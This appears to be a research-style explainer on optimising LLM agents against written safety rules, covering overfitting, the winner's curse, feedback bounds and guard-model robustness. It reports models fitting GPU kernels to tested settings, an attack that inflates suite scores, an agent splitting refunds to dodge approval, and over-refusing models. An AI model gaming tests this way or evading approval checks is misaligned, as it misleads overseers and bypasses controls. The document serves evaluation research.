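# Optimising LLM agents against written safety and privacy rules: overfitting, superficial compliance and distribution shift

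## How an agent is optimised against written rules

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to text. An LLM agent uses such a model to operate other software over many steps, for example to read email, search databases, pay out money or run code. Businesses that use agents usually write down what the agent must not do. A safety rule might ban deleting records without confirmation, and a privacy rule might ban showing one person's file to another. Developers turn the rules into tests, run the agent through them, try to fix the failures and repeat until the score is good enough.

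That procedure optimises a score, but the developers care about how the agent treats real people in cases nobody wrote a test for. OpenAI, in an account of how it measures whether models behave as intended, concedes that no developer can put a model in every possible environment, so evaluations have to serve as proxies. An agent can do very well on the proxy and still break the rules in use, or turn away people it should have helped.

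### A shop's support agent

Picture an online shop (invented, like every figure attached to it below). Its support agent chats with customers, looks up orders, edits accounts and pays refunds. The shop has written three rules:

1. Verify the customer's identity before changing anything in an account.
2. Never reveal another customer's data.
3. Get a manager's approval for any refund above £100.

Real policies look much like this. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, the retail agent must authenticate every user by email, or by name and postcode, even when the user has already supplied a user ID. It must refuse requests about anyone else, and before changing the database it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The shop's second rule is short but cruder than privacy, which, according to the theory of contextual integrity, depends on whether a flow of information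 fits the setting it came from.

The model cannot access the shop's database directly. It writes a tool call, a structured command such as "process refund, order 5512, £40". Ordinary software executes the command and returns the result, which the model reads before its next step. The software around the model is called the harness. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) counts the prompts, tools, control flow, memory and orchestration code as parts of it, and for a safety rule the permissions matter as well. The third rule could be a sentence about managers in the prompt, the model's standing instructions, but it would then depend on the model following it every time. It could also be a line of code in the permissions that rejects any refund above £100 without an approval number.

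### Rules, tests and scores

A test suite is a finite set of scenarios with a way of scoring each one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one scenario with its success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. The transcript is the full record of the attempt, and the outcome is the state of the world afterwards. The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader is the logic that scores the transcript, the outcome or both.

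Anthropic's example is a support agent handling a refund. Code checks that the agent called a tool to verify identity, refunded at most 100 and sent a confirmation, and that the ticket was resolved. A second language model uses a written rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Code graders are cheap to run and reproducible, but they reject valid behaviour that their author did not foresee. Model graders handle varied behaviour better, but their verdicts can change from run to run, and someone has to calibrate them against human judgement.

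Code can also grade the order of events. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules as formulas of temporal logic, a logic with operators for "always" and "eventually". The shop's first rule becomes: no account change unless an identity check came earlier in the same conversation. Each formula carries a weight, and a run's compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the rules the run broke}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}$$

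A run that breaks one rule of weight 3, out of a total weight of 10, scores 0.7. The average of these scores doesn't show how violations are spread across conversations. An agent could average 0.9 by breaking a tenth of the rules in every conversation, or by following every rule in nine conversations out of ten and breaking all of them in the tenth. For safety rules, the violation rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent breaks a rule, is more useful.

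Even that figure overstates how reliable agents are, because they behave differently from one run to the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent which succeeds in 75 per cent of trials has only about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row. By the same calculation, an agent that protects other customers' data in 99 per cent of conversations has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred without a leak.

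A test suite also needs cases in which the agent *should* act. If every test at the shop involves an impostor, an agent that refuses everyone gets full marks. Anthropic's engineers learned that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization" while building tests of when Claude should search the web.

### The loop

Suppose the shop starts with 50 tests, the top of the 20 to 50 range Anthropic suggests for a first suite drawn from real failures. The agent fails six. In four it accepts an order number as proof of identity, and in two it tells a caller where a spouse's parcel is. An engineer adds a line to the prompt saying that an order number does not prove who someone is. On the next run those four cases pass, but one that used to pass now fails because the agent asks an already verified customer to verify again. The engineer softens the line, then keeps editing and rerunning the tests until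 they all pass.

An optimiser is whatever changes the agent to raise its score. It can be an engineer, a training algorithm or a language model. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026), one coding agent writes the tests and another edits the prompt until the tests pass. All three kinds of optimiser work from the failures that the tests reveal, but they differ in how many changes they can try and which part of the agent they can change.

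### What the optimiser can change

The prompt and the harness are the easiest parts of an agent to change, and they matter a great deal. *Meta-Harness* (2026) cites a sixfold difference in performance on one benchmark from changing the harness around a fixed model. Its method gives a coding agent a folder with the source code, scores and execution records of every earlier attempt, and the agent proposes the next harness. Ursekar and colleagues measured how well current models do this kind of work, mainly by normalised gain, which is the fraction of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that the optimiser closes on cases it never saw. With the same coding software on a task called OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 closed 0.63 of the gap and GPT-5.6 Terra closed 0.14. None of the benchmark's four tasks tests rule-keeping, but a model that can raise a research score by rewriting the harness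 can presumably raise a compliance score the same way, whether by legitimate means or not.

Harness code can also enforce a rule while the agent runs. Elkoussy and Perez tested this with seven models on synthetic tasks, checking each proposed tool call against their formulas before execution. When the harness blocked a violating call with a warning, but let it through if the model repeated it, compliance rose for five of the seven models, including Gemma-4-31B, which went from 0.79 to 0.96. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It was the worst of the three conditions for four models, because it left them no chance to recover. This kind of check can't enforce rules such as "Always send a confirmation eventually", which can't be violated until the conversation is over.

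**The model's weights.** Weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning the model makes many attempts, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, built such a reward at OpenAI for chatbots. They broke a written policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental", and had another language model estimate the probability that each was true. The reward for a reply $c$ to a prompt $p$ was

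$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is an existing score for helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are mostly those probabilities, and the $w_i$ are weights fitted so that better replies outrank worse ones. In blind human review the resulting model avoided unsafe content 97.3 per cent of the time and answered 97.0 per cent of the requests it should have answered. A model that learned from human safety ratings instead managed 100 and 84.7 per cent.

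An agent's reward has to cover its actions as well as its words. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole run on tool choice, tool arguments, final reply and helpfulness, almost entirely with program code. On Qwen3-8B, training with this reward cut the average risk score over four safety benchmarks from 52.7 to 15.9, while function-calling accuracy fell from 83.7 to 79.5. A simpler reward, which rewarded only refusal on harmful requests and any tool call on harmless ones, cut the risk score to 24.2. On the larger Qwen3-14B the two rewards gave similar risk scores (24.8 against 26.4), so the advantage of a detailed rubric is less settled than the first result suggests. There is stronger evidence against the simpler reward from a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose function-calling accuracy it reduced to zero.

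A guard model is a separate classifier that labels requests, replies or actions as allowed or not. *NOMOS* (2026) distinguishes well-known guards such as Llama Guard, which judge text, from a gate on tool calls, which governs what the agent does. A text filter at the shop would find nothing wrong with a courteous message sent alongside an unapproved £400 refund. Before a tool call runs, the guard in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) receives the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the visible state of the system and the tool's description, then rates the call on a five-step scale from pass to block. It has to check the call's arguments, because an agent can use a legitimate transfer tool to send an amount over the limit.

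A developer who adds a guard still has to optimise the guard itself. *NOMOS* describes an earlier system in which a language model wrote guard code from a policy document and repaired it until it passed a set of generated tests. The paper points out that this gives assurance only for what the tests cover.

Developers can use one set of rules for testing, enforcement and training. Elkoussy and Perez used the same formulas to score runs, to block calls and as the main part of a training reward. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, this way raised its mean compliance on 360 tasks from 0.56 to 0.78 and its rate of correct answers from 13 to 57 per cent. A single rule set keeps testing, training and enforcement consistent, but a mistake in the rules affects all three. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that perfect compliance does not make a harmful procedure safe.

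### The objective

Write $\theta$ for everything the optimiser can change, $U(\theta)$ for the agent's average usefulness and $V(\theta)$ for its measured violation rate. The developer's problem is then

$$\max_\theta\; U(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\theta) \le d$$

where $d$ is the highest violation rate the developer will tolerate. Usefulness has to appear, since zero violations are easy to get without it. In Mu and colleagues' first run on human ratings, the model refused every request in the evaluation set that it should have answered, and scored "perfect" on safety.

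In *Safe RLHF*, a study of chatbots, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) began with the requirement that every response be harmless. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they set a limit on the average instead. If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day and sets $d$ at half a per cent, 50 violations a day are within the limit, and the formula allows all 50 to fall on the same kind of customer.

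In practice optimisers usually work on a penalised form:

$$\max_\theta\; U(\theta) - \lambda V(\theta)$$

The number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much extra usefulness is needed to offset an increase in violations. Let $U$ be the share of conversations the shop's agent resolves, and let $\lambda$ be 5. A new prompt raises $U$ from 80 to 86 per cent and the violation rate from 1 to 2 per cent. The objective rises by 6 − 5 = 1 point, so the optimiser keeps the prompt. If $\lambda$ were 10, the objective would fall by 4 points and the optimiser would reject the prompt. Dai and colleagues' algorithm raises or lowers $\lambda$ during training according to how the model's average cost compares with the limit.

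Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep $\lambda$ fixed and penalise only the excess over the limit, using the objective $U - \lambda\max(V-d,\,0)$. Their theorem gives the size of $\lambda$ needed to keep the overshoot below a small $\varepsilon$. If usefulness runs from 0 to 1, breaking the limit can never gain more than 1. At $\lambda = 100$, the penalty for an overshoot of more than 0.01 is greater than 1, so the best solution never includes it. They state the bound as $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ for rewards of size at most $R_{\max}$, but if rewards can also be negative, the range doubles and so must $\lambda$. The guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which training only approaches, and the experiments use a moderate $\lambda$ rather than the one the theorem requires.

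An agent can make the same trade-off at each step of a task. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model list safety constraints before a task, then favour actions whose contribution to the goal, minus their side effects, is high. With GPT-4, now an old model, the share of simulated tasks with unsafe side effects fell from 22 to 7 per cent, and helpfulness dropped only slightly.

Each of these formulas contains a measured violation rate, which can be wrong. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks how a character might pick a lock. The reply, that the character can't without a lockpick and should call a locksmith, is harmless. The cost model from *Safe RLHF* scored it 0.80, well into the unsafe range, apparently because of its vocabulary. Optimising against such a score will teach the model to avoid certain words, even in harmless replies.

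### From the score to real use

Four violation rates separate a clean test report from what happens to customers. The figures are invented.

| Rate | Which cases | Judged by | Shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | the tests in the suite | the suite's graders | 0% |
| $a$ | all cases of that kind | the same graders | 3% |
| $b$ | all cases of that kind | the rule's purpose | 8% |
| $c$ | real use | the rule's purpose | 12% |

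The gap between the report and reality is $c - v$, and it splits into three parts:

$$c - v = (a - v) + (b - a) + (c - b)$$

For the shop, the total of 12 is made up of 3 from overfitting, 5 from superficial compliance and 4 from distribution shift. In the overfitting cases, the prompt now covers order numbers because the tests did, but the agent still accepts a photo of a delivery slip as proof of identity. This part also includes the effect of chance on which cases were in the test suite. Superficial compliance occurs when a customer is owed £240 and the agent pays it as three refunds of £80, so that no single call triggers the grader for the approval rule. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use, as when parents start writing in about their children's accounts in December.

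The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any numbers. It is useful because each part calls for different evidence and a different repair. Measuring $a$ requires fresh cases of the same kind, scored by the same graders. Measuring $b$ requires people who understand the rule's purpose to read those same cases, and measuring $c$ requires them to read real conversations. More tests of the old kind would shrink $a$ but would not affect the refund-splitting.

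Any part can be negative. Graders can be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42 to 95 per cent after Anthropic fixed faults, such as a grader that rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…", and also loosened the harness. Models can also behave better in real use than in tests, as OpenAI found when some of its models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable evaluations.

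The split between the two causes also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the shop's graders, applied to real conversations, would report 5 per cent. Changing the conditions first would raise the rate from 3 to 5, and changing the judge would then raise it from 5 to 12. Distribution shift would account for 2 points instead of 4, and superficial compliance for 7 instead of 5. The total stays the same, but this order counts violations that need both a weak check and an unfamiliar situation under superficial compliance, while the equation above counts them under distribution shift.

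Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) split a similar gap in image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks using the original procedures, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the drop into an adaptivity gap (overfitting to a much-used test set), a distribution gap and random sampling error. They had no term for superficial compliance because they treated the image labels as correct. Although models had been tuned on the same images for a decade, those that led on the old tests still led on the new ones, and by wider margins. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than overfitting. This finding may not extend fully to agents, since the shop's suite has only 50 conversations, compared with 10,000 images in the new ImageNet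 test set.

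## Overfitting to a finite set of tests

A suite of 50 conversations is small enough for a bad agent to pass by luck. Suppose a prompt breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the shop's conversations, and the tests are independent examples of those conversations. The prompt passes any one test with probability 0.9, so it passes all 50 with probability $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5 per cent. If the shop writes a single prompt and tests it once, a prompt this bad is therefore unlikely to pass.

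An optimiser, though, writes many prompts and keeps the best. If it writes 100, all equally bad and independent of each other, the chance that at least one passes every test is

$$1-(1-0.9^{50})^{100}\approx 0.40$$

The shop would then deploy an agent that breaks a rule in one in ten conversations, despite passing every test. This can happen even if nobody reads the tests or tries to cheat. Statisticians call it the winner's curse. The candidate with the top score has usually had some luck, so its score overstates its quality.

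Doubling the suite to 100 tests cuts that 40 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Milder faults are much harder to catch. A prompt that breaks a rule in 2 per cent of conversations passes 50 tests 36 per cent of the time, and 100 tests 13 per cent of the time, even before any selection. Real candidates, however, resemble one another because an optimiser tends to change a few lines at a time, so a hundred versions of one prompt provide fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky pass.

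### What feedback adds

The shop's engineer didn't draw prompts at random either, but read four failures in which the agent accepted an order number as proof of identity and wrote the next prompt to fix them. From then on the prompt depends on the tests, so the calculation above no longer holds.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, puts an upper limit on the damage by counting how much the optimiser can learn. This argument is standard in the statistics of data reuse.

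1. Count the feedback in bits. An answer such as "the new prompt scored higher than the old one" is one bit, so ten rounds of it make $k = 10$.
2. The optimiser can choose its next candidate only on the basis of the answers so far. Ten yes-or-no answers can arrive in at most $2^{10}$ patterns, and the whole process, starting prompt included, can produce at most $2^{k+1}$ different candidates. In principle someone could list them all before drawing a single test.
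3. Take any one candidate on that list. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average score over $N$ independent tests exceeds its true average by more than $r$ with probability at most $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$, where $B$ is the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.
4. The chance that any candidate on the list gets that lucky is at most the sum of the individual chances. Set the sum equal to a tolerable risk $\beta$ and solve for $r$.

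The result is

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With probability at least $1-\beta$, no candidate's score overstates its true performance by more than $r$. The possible overstatement therefore grows like $\sqrt{k/N}$, where $k$ is the number of bits of feedback and $N$ is the number of tests.

For an agent that passes every test, the third step can use the exact probability $(1-p)^{50}$, where $p$ is the true violation rate, which gives a tighter limit. If the shop writes one prompt and it passes all 50 tests, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 6 per cent. After ten rounds of yes-or-no feedback, passing all 50 tests guarantees only that the rate is below 19 per cent, at the same confidence. If the optimiser sees which of the 50 tests passed in each round, it can receive up to 500 bits, and the limit rises to 99.9 per cent, which is practically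 useless. Extra tests wouldn't help in this last case, because each one adds ten more bits. An engineer who reads whole transcripts receives far more information than that.

Gallego works through a similar case with ten rounds and three test settings. Even with one bit of feedback per round, the possible inflation is larger than the whole range of scores. Certifying the result to within a tenth of that range would take about 530 settings with one-bit feedback, and about 67,000 with the detailed measurements that Gallego's optimisers received.

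These are worst-case figures, and reaching them takes a fairly contrived strategy. Gallego proves that it is possible, using an attack that is easy to adapt to the shop. Suppose the agent can treat customers differently by the first letter of their surname, and that all letters are equally common. The optimiser submits an agent that applies the rules strictly to customers under A and loosely to those under B, then checks whether it beats a neutral agent on the suite. If it does, the suite contains more As than Bs. The optimiser repeats this for each remaining pair of letters, then builds a final agent that is strict with whichever letter of each pair is more common in the suite. Across all customers, this agent is exactly as good as the neutral one, since each letter treated strictly is paired with one treated loosely. On the suite it scores higher, by an amount that matches the square-root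 formula up to a constant. The attack works only if candidates can recognise features of individual cases and behave differently on them.

Developers usually want a suite to give separate scores for each rule and for usefulness. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out how this affects the number of tests needed. They start from the Ladder, a leaderboard scheme that publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. Under that scheme, the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions $k$, just as it would if nobody adapted to the results. Once the leaderboard tracks roughly $\log k$ criteria and users may weight them as they please, the number needed grows like $\sqrt{k}$. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, that is an increase from about 14 tests to 1,000.

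Allouah and Duchi also ran an attack on the published results of four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a program that sends every question to one of two existing models according to a random rule. After thousands of submissions, the attacker combined the rules that had looked good into one final router by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed scores for each task, that router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95.2 per cent of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When it showed only new overall records, the figure was 48.5 per cent. The gap between the two settings varied by benchmark, from 99.2 against 0.8 per cent on one to 88.4 against 76.0 per cent on another. No final router came first on the fresh questions. The attack was deliberate, and they leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem.

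### Programs that recognise their test settings

Gallego's experiment is evidence that an optimiser can find part of this trick without anyone suggesting it. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Ten of the 22 tasks came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Each task had a few test settings, such as particular problem sizes. The score combined the kernel's speed on all the settings and was zero if the kernel gave a wrong answer on any of them.

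In each round the model received the task description, the best program so far, and the speed and correctness of its last attempt on every test setting. It then wrote a new version, which the loop kept only if the score went up. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once on a held-out setting. The task descriptions required programs that worked for any setting.

Of 65 searches, 53 ended with a program at least 5 per cent faster than the original on the tested settings. In 16 of those 53 (30 per cent), the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting. Gallego examined each failure by hand.

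| What went wrong | Programs | Example | Speed on tested settings | Speed on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code for the tested settings, neglected code for the rest | 9 | Opus 4.7, a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong code in a part that no test ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, another proof step | 36.5× | wrong answers |
| A strategy that suited only the tested data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting numbers into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
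| No fault, because the hardware was already at its limit | 2 | Opus 4.7, a wave simulation | 1.26× | 1.00× |

In the first example, every tested setting used polynomials of degree 2. Opus added a fast path for degree 2, described it in its notes as "the benchmark case", and left everything else to slower general code. The task description banned hard-coding such values, and the winning program complied by reading the degree at run time and branching on it.

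A reviewer who searched the code for suspicious conditions would have missed two cases of overfitting. In a multiplication task, Opus rewrote a shared routine to be fast when the program used it three times per thread, as in the tests. The held-out mode used it fifteen times per thread, ran out of fast memory and fell to about a third of the original speed. Opus never mentioned that mode in ten rounds of notes. In the second case, one of the two programs with wrong answers contained a constant that was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion.

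Nobody asked the models to game the test, and none of them saw a held-out result during the search. However, three task descriptions revealed the held-out setting by mistake, and four winning programs passed because they contained special code for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and ran those searches again, all four special cases disappeared, and one result on the held-out setting fell from a 2.31× speed-up to 0.68×. The 30 per cent figure therefore understates how often the models fitted their programs to known settings. It is also imprecise, because Gallego ran each search once on one type of chip. When Gallego repeated three Opus searches, one failed again through a different special case, one gave the same harmless result, and one did not reproduce its original gain.

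The 30 per cent rate for GPU programs is no guide to how often a safety prompt will fail. A kernel receives its problem size as a plain number, so one short line of code can recognise a tested setting. A shop's customers write in free text, so it would be hard to write a refund-policy prompt that singled out the 50 tested conversations. Code for one size can also run faster than code for every size, so optimising for speed directly rewards specialisation. Some of Gallego's held-out settings also differed in kind from the tested ones, for instance by replacing evenly spread data with heavily skewed data, which this report calls distribution shift.

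Here too, nothing in the loop penalises bad behaviour on untested cases. If the optimiser can edit the shop's harness, it can add a check on the refund tool, which the tests use, and leave the store-credit tool unchecked. Harness code can also read order numbers, customer IDs and amounts, which are the kind of identifying features that the surname attack needs. In a prompt, the more likely fault is a rule that is too narrow. For example, "An order number does not prove who someone is" fixes the failures that the engineer saw, but "Accept only an email address, or a name and postcode" also covers delivery slips. Gallego thinks it plausible that the same kinds of failure occur with agents and tool use, but did not test this.

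### Prompts and harnesses that stop transferring

Several groups have since measured how well optimised prompts hold up on new tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) optimised the prompt of an agent that searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. Their optimiser, GEPA, uses a language model to read the records of weak runs and rewrite the prompt. It learned from 24 tasks and chose among seven candidate prompts on another 24. They then tested the chosen prompt on 500 tasks with unseen topics. The average score rose by 0.202 (from 0.672 to 0.874) on the 24 tasks used for choosing, about two and a half times the rise of 0.079 (from 0.702 to 0.781) on the 500 new tasks.

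Lumer and colleagues tested for memorisation because nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key listing training questions with their answers. On the 24 questions used to optimise the prompt, the gain was 0.090, hardly more than on unfamiliar topics, so the answer key had contributed almost nothing. They attribute the gap to the winner's curse, since the optimiser had picked the best of several candidates on 24 tasks with a noisy language model as judge. Two more runs with different random seeds support this. The gap between the two gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, while the gain on new tasks stayed positive each time.

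In the same study, the optimiser's prompts gained 0.075 on new tasks when it received separate comments on each aspect of a report, but lost 0.021 when it received one overall number, though each figure averages only two runs. This does not contradict the feedback bound, which limits how far a score can mislead but does not cover how much real improvement the feedback makes possible. An engineer who learns only that the shop's agent scored 88 per cent does not know what to fix. Detailed feedback can help the agent improve and still make its visible score less trustworthy, so a developer may well want the detail for tuning and other tests for the final measurement.

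Sometimes the optimised prompt ends up worse than the original. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used GEPA to optimise an agent's prompt on 12 hard command-line tasks, and the pass rate on those tasks rose from 62.5 to 70.8 per cent. They then added ten tasks. Across all 22, the optimised agent passed 54.5 per cent and the original 56.8 per cent, which implies pass rates of about 35 and 50 per cent on the new tasks. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, much of it lessons from individual tasks. Meta-Harness, which rewrites harness code, did much better, passing about 70 per cent of the new tasks. Its accepted change was a general fix to how the agent detects that a command has finished and handles malformed tool calls. The evidence from the new tasks is weak because there were only ten, with two attempts each. The three researchers also work for RELAI,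 whose own optimiser performed best in the comparison.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe this sort of growth with a simple measure:

$$\text{inefficiency} = \text{prompt length} \times (1-\bar{s})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average share of inputs to which the prompt's instructions apply. Their example is a counting task. "List each item in the input one by one" helps with every question, and an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables helps with very few. They optimised prompts on easy puzzles and tested them on harder ones, using small models. With Phi-3.5-Mini, prompts from an optimiser called REVOLVE did worse than a plain instruction to reason step by step on all six test sets, for example 43.4 against 57.0 per cent on one type of logic puzzle. With Qwen2-7B, REVOLVE's prompts beat the plain one on four of the six, so the harm depends a good deal on the model. Growth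 isn't inevitable either. In *SAGE* (2026), one optimiser's prompt swelled to about 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) on one dataset and transferred badly, but on another dataset the same method settled on the shortest prompts of any it was compared with.

Optimised harnesses have a mixed record. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that harness search tends to memorise its training tasks, with gains that shrink or vanish on other tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let models rewrite a harness on some command-line tasks and found that the gains generalised poorly to others. Even on the tasks used in the search, average success rose only from 67.6 to 69.7 per cent. The original harness reached 82.0 per cent when it was given five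 attempts at each task and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. Much of the apparent improvement from rewriting a harness may therefore come from repeated attempts. Rewriting was useful for long games, where it beat their baseline by 80 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

In *EMHO* (2026), a study of agents that navigate and handle objects, later rounds in several runs kept or raised the score on the search tasks while performance on new tasks levelled off or fell, although the final harness still beat the original on the new tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that a harness tuned for classifying texts did slightly better than the original on the first attempt on two unfamiliar datasets, but on every unfamiliar dataset it was less likely to succeed at least once in 64 attempts. By contrast, *AutoSaddler* (2026) optimised a harness in one simulated world that still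 scored 5.9 points higher than the base harness in another.

These studies all measure task success, and none counts broken rules. The shop would probably notice overfitting in its refund process sooner than in its identity checks, because customers complain when a refund fails but nobody complains when the agent lets an impostor in.

### Guard models on new prompts

A guard model can be overfitted before the shop optimises anything, because its developer may have trained it on prompts that later appear in its tests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten publicly available guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but it classified 91.0 per cent of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8 per cent of the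 new ones. All nine guards for which Young tabulated the drop did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

One explanation is contamination, meaning that the training data included the public prompts or close copies of them. Young considers this possible but says the study can't prove it. Another explanation is that the new prompts are harder and of a different kind. Public prompts tend to ask outright for something harmful, such as a script to hijack computers, while Young's new prompts phrase the request in the language of business or research. Across all the guards, the error rate was 96.8 per cent on 28 requests in corporate language and between 8.9 and 27.8 per cent on prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. A guard that mostly matches alarming words would show this pattern even if it had never been trained on the public prompts.

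The new set also has a larger share of prompts that guards should refuse, 135 of 145 compared with 800 of 1,300 in the public set, so a lenient guard would score lower on it for that reason alone. This explains little of Qwen3Guard's fall, because Young's totals imply that it caught roughly 90 per cent of the harmful public prompts and at most 36 per cent of the harmful new ones. The margin of error on the new set, 8.2 points, is also far too small to account for the fall. The choice of new prompts is a more serious worry, because Young wrote them to get past guards. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access a vendor database. Whether a guard should block that question without any other context is debatable, even though the annotators agreed closely on the labels.

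A guard whose score drops only a little can still protect poorly. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2 to 49.7 per cent, but a guard that blocked everything would have scored 93 per cent on the new prompts.

*GuardNet* (2026) offers stronger support for contamination. A public classifier called protectai-v2 had an F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. F1 combines the share of attacks a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right, so zero means it caught none. The perfect score is suspicious because of the overlap. The zero is harder to interpret, since JailbreakBench consists of plain requests, some harmful and some benign, and may test a different skill. *GuardNet* treats these prompts as unseen, whereas Young counts JailbreakBench among the public material. Whether a prompt is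 new depends on the guard's training data, and buyers usually can't find out what that included.

Under either explanation, a published score is weak evidence of how well the guard will handle messages from the shop's own customers. If the guard memorised its tests, the shop needs to test it on new messages to know how well it works. The guard also needs different training if it fails on politely worded requests.

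### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

Overfitting in practice is usually much milder than the bound permits. Recht and colleagues found that after researchers had reused the ImageNet test set for a decade, the ranking of models still held on a new one. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite a similar result from more than a hundred Kaggle data-science competitions, where comparing public and final rankings revealed little serious overfitting. They propose that this is because good strategies are short.

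The same counting argument applies here. Suppose a message of at most 32 tokens is enough for a competent stranger to rebuild the winning solution without seeing the test data. There are only so many messages of that length, and someone could have listed them in advance, so quirks of the tests can't account for much of the rebuilt solution's score. The message is too short to hold a long list of special cases.

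To test this, one Claude agent, the explorer, developed machine-learning models for eight datasets and saw only its score on a validation set (the visible tests). A second agent condensed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens. A third rebuilt the model from that prompt and the training data, without access to the validation set or the explorer's code. In 38 of 41 cases where the explorer had set a new best score, the model built from the 32-token prompt came within 5 per cent of that score or beat it. With an empty prompt, the third agent only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompt did contain useful information. In a separate experiment, the explorer saw only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best. It matched or slightly beat its results with full scores on all eight datasets.

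Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the theory fail by giving explorers the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10 per cent higher than the score on fresh data, often because the explorer had trained on the validation examples. None of those 38 gains remained after a 128-token summary. This check also raised a false alarm at 6 of the other 64 points.

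This is good evidence that adaptive search can be harmless, and it limits how much one should infer from Gallego's 30 per cent. But overfitting was less likely under these conditions, because the validation sets held thousands of examples or more and, in the ordinary runs, the agent never saw any of them. Gallego's models had only a few settings, saw results for each, and could write code that recognised them. A team that tunes a prompt on 50 conversations and reads every failed transcript is closer to Gallego's case.

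The formal guarantee also weakens quickly as the suite shrinks. For a 32-token message and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound that Bertran and colleagues use allows an error of about 6 points with 50,000 tests and about 20 points with 5,000. It gives no guarantee with 50. They note that the bound is loose because it treats every random string of tokens as a possible strategy.

Brevity may still protect the shop to some extent. Lumer and colleagues found a hint of this when they stripped the memorised answers from their research agent's optimised prompt and kept only the general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. On 100 new tasks, this version recovered 0.047 of the full prompt's gain of 0.083, although with so few tasks the 0.047 could be due to chance.

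The shop could run a similar check on its own prompt. It would summarise the latest edits in a sentence, give that sentence and the original prompt to someone who has never seen the tests, and score the prompt they write. The summary would preserve a rule such as "Accept only an email address, or a name and postcode". If the score drops sharply, the summary may have been poor, but more likely the edits fitted only particular test conversations.

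## Passing the check without following the rule

Testing on fresh cases reveals overfitting, because an overfitted agent does worse on them. Superficial compliance is harder to find, because the behaviour passes the check on fresh cases too. The shop's agent could split every large refund into payments under £100, and the approval grader would pass them all. A reader has to know why the shop wanted a manager involved to see anything wrong.

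The term describes what an agent does, whatever its motive. The agent may have split the refund to avoid the manager, or it may have tried £240, got an error message and found that smaller sums went through. Either way, the shop has paid out £240 without approval. Motive matters when the shop chooses a fix, because an agent that was trying to avoid the manager will probably look for another way once this one closes.

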